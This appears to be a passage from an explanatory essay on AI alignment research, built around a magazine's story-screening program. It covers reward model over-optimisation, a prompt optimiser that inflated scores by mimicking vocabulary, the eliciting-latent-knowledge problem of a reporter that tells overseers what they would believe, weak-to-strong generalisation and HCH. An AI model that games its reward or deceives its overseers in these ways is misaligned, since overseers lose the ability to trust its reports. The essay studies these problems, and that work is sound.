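| Stories written (n) | Distance (d) | Improvement in quality (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at about 150 stories. A publisher who watched only the reward model's score would continue past that point, because the score would still be rising.

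Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, without deriving them from a theory. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation against them did less harm.

Random errors alone wouldn't make quality fall. If a story's score were its quality plus an unrelated error, and quality and error followed bell curves of the same width, each extra point of score would still bring half a point of quality on average. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the outputs become unlike the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers. The learned objective then fails in much the same way as a written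 one that omits an attribute.

### What later work changed

The same pattern appears in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

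A flawed score doesn't always make quality decline, however. If the reward model gives every story five points too many, it still ranks them correctly, and picking the top one does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a similar example. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. The paper also describes a system that optimised a model's instructions. One change raised the score for the model's rationales from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by mimicking vocabulary, but the model identified defects no more precisely than before.

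More comparisons improve quality, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a larger model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best quality they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the improvement were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would make it only about 40 per cent larger.

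Their explanation is that M comparisons cover at most 2M outputs. If quality follows a bell curve and knowing the quality of one output gives no information about any other, the learner can do no better than pick the best of those 2M, and the best of a large random sample improves very slowly as the sample grows. The assumption seems too strict for stories, since an editor's opinion of one ghost story is some guide to their opinion of the next. The formula nevertheless fitted the experiments well. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, and in a few cases slightly better, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth is slow under either.

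Neither experiment used human judges. Gao and colleagues point out that their method therefore misses a second gap, between the labels people give and what they want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. The people who approved it gave sincere labels based on what they could see.

### Reporting the truth or what people would believe

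*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. For each possible series of actions, the system predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge how good each predicted video looks, and the system carries out the actions whose video they judge best. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond while making the camera show it still in place.

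To predict this misleading video, the system must have worked out somehow that the camera would be tampered with. Christiano and colleagues want to train an extra part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions using what the system has worked out. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. But two quite different reporters would do equally well in this training:

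- The direct translator looks up where the diamond is in the system's own model of the room, then puts the answer into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people are right, so correct labels can't distinguish between them, a problem called underdetermination. If a convincing video falsely shows the diamond in place, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Adding such videos to the training data makes matters worse, because the people labelling them will be fooled and answer "safe", so the human simulator will fit the labels better than the direct translator. More cameras could help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to depend on having more sensors than a powerful system could fool.

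The magazine could have the same problem with plagiarism. Suppose someone submits an obscure story from the 1950s with the names changed. The editor has never read the story and labels it "original", but it was in the program's pretraining data. If the program is trained on such labels, it might learn to report either whether a story is copied or whether the editor would notice.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives a formal version of this argument. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that the system can learn, a system that earns the best possible reward under every condition must reproduce those mistakes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some later, training may produce either an honest system or one that simulates the evaluator. The second result assumes that the training method does not favour any system over another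 that performs equally well, so it might not apply to a method that favours honest systems on other grounds, perhaps by examining their internal workings.

Such a method is hard to find. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for proposals. *ELK prize results* describes one idea, which was to reward a reporter whose answers depend more on the system's internal state, since a human simulator needs little of the information in that state. The counterexample was a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the things a person might believe.

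*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under several levels of oversight, from poor to good, so that its behaviour may generalise to oversight by an ideal evaluator. The paper cites evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it, which makes the approach plausible. However, a model could instead learn to expect an evaluator who is harder to fool but still fallible.

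An honest reporter's answer is less clear when the question is about taste. Whether a story belongs in the editor's magazine depends largely on what she thinks, unlike whether someone copied it. On a question of taste, the two reporters would differ only if she had missed something that would change her mind, such as a borrowed plot or a joke. The honest reporter would then give the verdict she would reach if she knew about it.

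### Learners that do better than their labels

The proof leaves room for a learner to improve on a teacher whose mistakes it doesn't learn. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by using a small language model to teach a much larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure. Researchers fine-tune the small model on correct answers and have it label new cases. They fine-tune the large model on those labels, then fine-tune another copy on correct answers to see how well it could have done. The result is the share of the gap that the pupil recovers:

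share recovered = (pupil − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the pupil 70 per cent and the copy trained on correct answers 80 per cent, the pupil has recovered half the gap, even though 40 per cent of the labels it learned from were wrong.

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) tried the same three kinds of task, with similar results:

| Task | Burns and colleagues | *Explanation, Debate, Align* |
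|---|---|---|
| Language tests | over 20% recovered, even with very weak teachers | often over 50% for the largest pupils |
| Chess puzzles | decent when teacher and pupil are close in size, worse for larger pupils | worse for larger pupils |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | about 10% | rarely over 20% |

*DC-W2S* (2026) uses weak labels to train a model that checks steps of biological reasoning. It attributes the pupil's advantage to better internal representations, which even unreliable labels may bring out. Burns and colleagues also proposed changing the training to strengthen the pupil's confidence in its own predictions.

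The advantage can disappear on unfamiliar cases. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that when the kind of case changed, pupils trained in the ordinary way often did worse than their teachers. The researchers' method uses several teachers and learns how much to rely on each. It gave more weight to the more accurate teachers and beat the alternatives by more than 30 per cent on unfamiliar cases.

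These experiments show that a learner can be more accurate than its labels, but they are weak evidence that it could improve on human values. The researchers, like Goldberg, had correct answers to check their learners against, but the publisher has none for the editor's verdicts. Making the screening program more confident in its own predictions would help if they were better than her verdicts and do harm if they were worse.

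A small model's errors may be haphazard enough for a large model to ignore. But people's errors about what is good are often consistent, and the same errors appear throughout pretraining text. A model trained on people's labels may therefore learn a shared prejudice more easily than the better judgement it has displaced. Predicting people's preferences, the task closest to values, also gave the poorest results. Even a perfect score on it would only mean that the model matched the people who compared the answers, including where the answers had fooled them.

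### Ramanujan in small steps

People can also assess work that is too hard for one person by dividing it into steps they can check. Christiano proposed an extreme version of this, which Alex Zhu explains in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018). A person receives a question, splits it into easier ones, and passes each to a copy of himself, who can split it further. This imaginary tree of short deliberations is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Nobody could build it, but in Christiano's plan, teams of AI assistants divide up work in a similar way and help a person supervise the next, more capable assistant.

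Some tasks are easier to divide than one might expect. Hugh could work on a hard mathematical problem by asking his copies to list possible approaches, having others try each one, and repeating the process on the smaller problems that result. The FAQ claims that all difficult insights come from chains of easier ones. It estimates that someone with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in two billion years. It gets this figure by multiplying 2,000 years by 100 three times, and each of these numbers is a guess.

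In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Zhu raises a difficulty about the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose results came to him in flashes. A friend once read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as those to its right, and the task is to find n and that house's number. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such problems. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, then asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

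A few of Hugh's copies could check a solution in minutes by confirming that, with 288 houses, the house numbers on each side of house 204 add up to 20,706. But this check doesn't explain why Ramanujan thought of continued fractions. Zhu accepts that explicit steps are enough to verify Ramanujan's results, most of which later mathematicians have proved, but he sees no reason to think such steps could reproduce the intuition that led to them. As he understands Christiano's plan, the steps would have to reproduce it, because the tree should be able to match all the knowledge in the system it supervises, including whatever lies behind that system's intuitive judgements.

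One reply to Zhu's question is that Ramanujan probably didn't think completely differently from other brilliant mathematicians, so a tree that could imitate them could imitate him. This still assumes that the tree could imitate the others. Another reply is that the tree could take apart a machine that reasoned like Ramanujan, find out why it worked, and then reason the same way. But this might take vastly more effort than running the machine. A more modest option is to reject any reasoning that the tree couldn't understand within a set amount of work. That would be safer, but it could exclude good reasoning, just as the magazine could miss good stories if it printed only those whose merits someone could explain.

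The editor's judgement is harder to divide than Ramanujan's in one respect, because nobody can prove her verdicts afterwards. Suppose 40 readers each take one page of a story and pass a summary to the next. They could find every cliché, but the last reader wouldn't know whether the ending was moving, since that depends on having read the other 39 pages. Polanyi would say that these readers attend to the parts and so can't attend from them to the whole. The magazine could add someone to read the whole story, but she would need the editor's tacit judgement. The FAQ similarly concedes that people translating between languages may at some point have to rely on the fact that one thing commonly leads to another, without being able to break it down further.

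### Correction that never finishes

If the original labels don't cover new cases, and people can't always divide those cases into steps, somebody has to go on judging them. With reward models, this means collecting comparisons of the latest outputs and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated what this would achieve if the total distance d were divided equally among k rounds of reinforcement learning. It would raise final quality by

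β × d × log k

Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. The calculation also implies that fresh comparisons reduce the harm from outputs moving away from the training data, but not the loss from ordinary random error. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which nobody had tested. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

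Christiano's plan also relies on assistants that are very cautious about whether they are really helping and that check with people when unsure, a quality he calls corrigibility. He thinks it is simple enough to teach and tends to strengthen itself, since a cautious assistant will try to learn how it might be going wrong. The FAQ acknowledges that he could be mistaken and would then be far more pessimistic about the whole plan. It also accepts that an assistant will get many details of people's values wrong, as long as the assistant avoids catastrophes. Such errors would be harder to accept at a magazine, because an editor's taste consists largely of such details.

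A screening program could pass the editor every story it can't classify with high confidence. But it would also reject some good stories with high confidence, so she needs to check some of those rejections too. Suppose the program passes her 150 of the year's 1,000 submissions and rejects the other 850, including nine that she would have printed. If she reads 50 of the rejected stories, chosen at random, there is a 58 per cent chance that she will find none of the nine. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, she would have to read about 240. The publisher bought the program to save her this reading, and will be tempted to cut the checks as soon as a few of them find nothing.

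She also has to remain a good judge. If she reads mainly what the program selects, she may lose her sense of what an ordinary submission is like, and her taste may drift towards the program's. She would then correct it less often even if it hadn't improved. This is conjecture, but the magazine could test it by mixing in stories she judged before it had the program and checking whether her verdicts had changed. If they had, someone would need to find out whether she had learned something or had just got used to the program's choices.

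Her corrections should also come with some explanation. When she rejects a ghost story of a kind she used to accept, a bare "reject" doesn't show whether the old label was always wrong or was right in the spring, before she grew tired of ghosts. For cases like the copied story from the 1950s, she needs evidence from outside the program, such as a search of old magazines, because a program that reports what she would believe won't help.

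Some stories should wait even if the program is confident. For example, the magazine has no agreed standard yet for the first stories written as recipes. Holding such stories back would leave some writers waiting months for an answer, and the editor would have to write to them to explain why.
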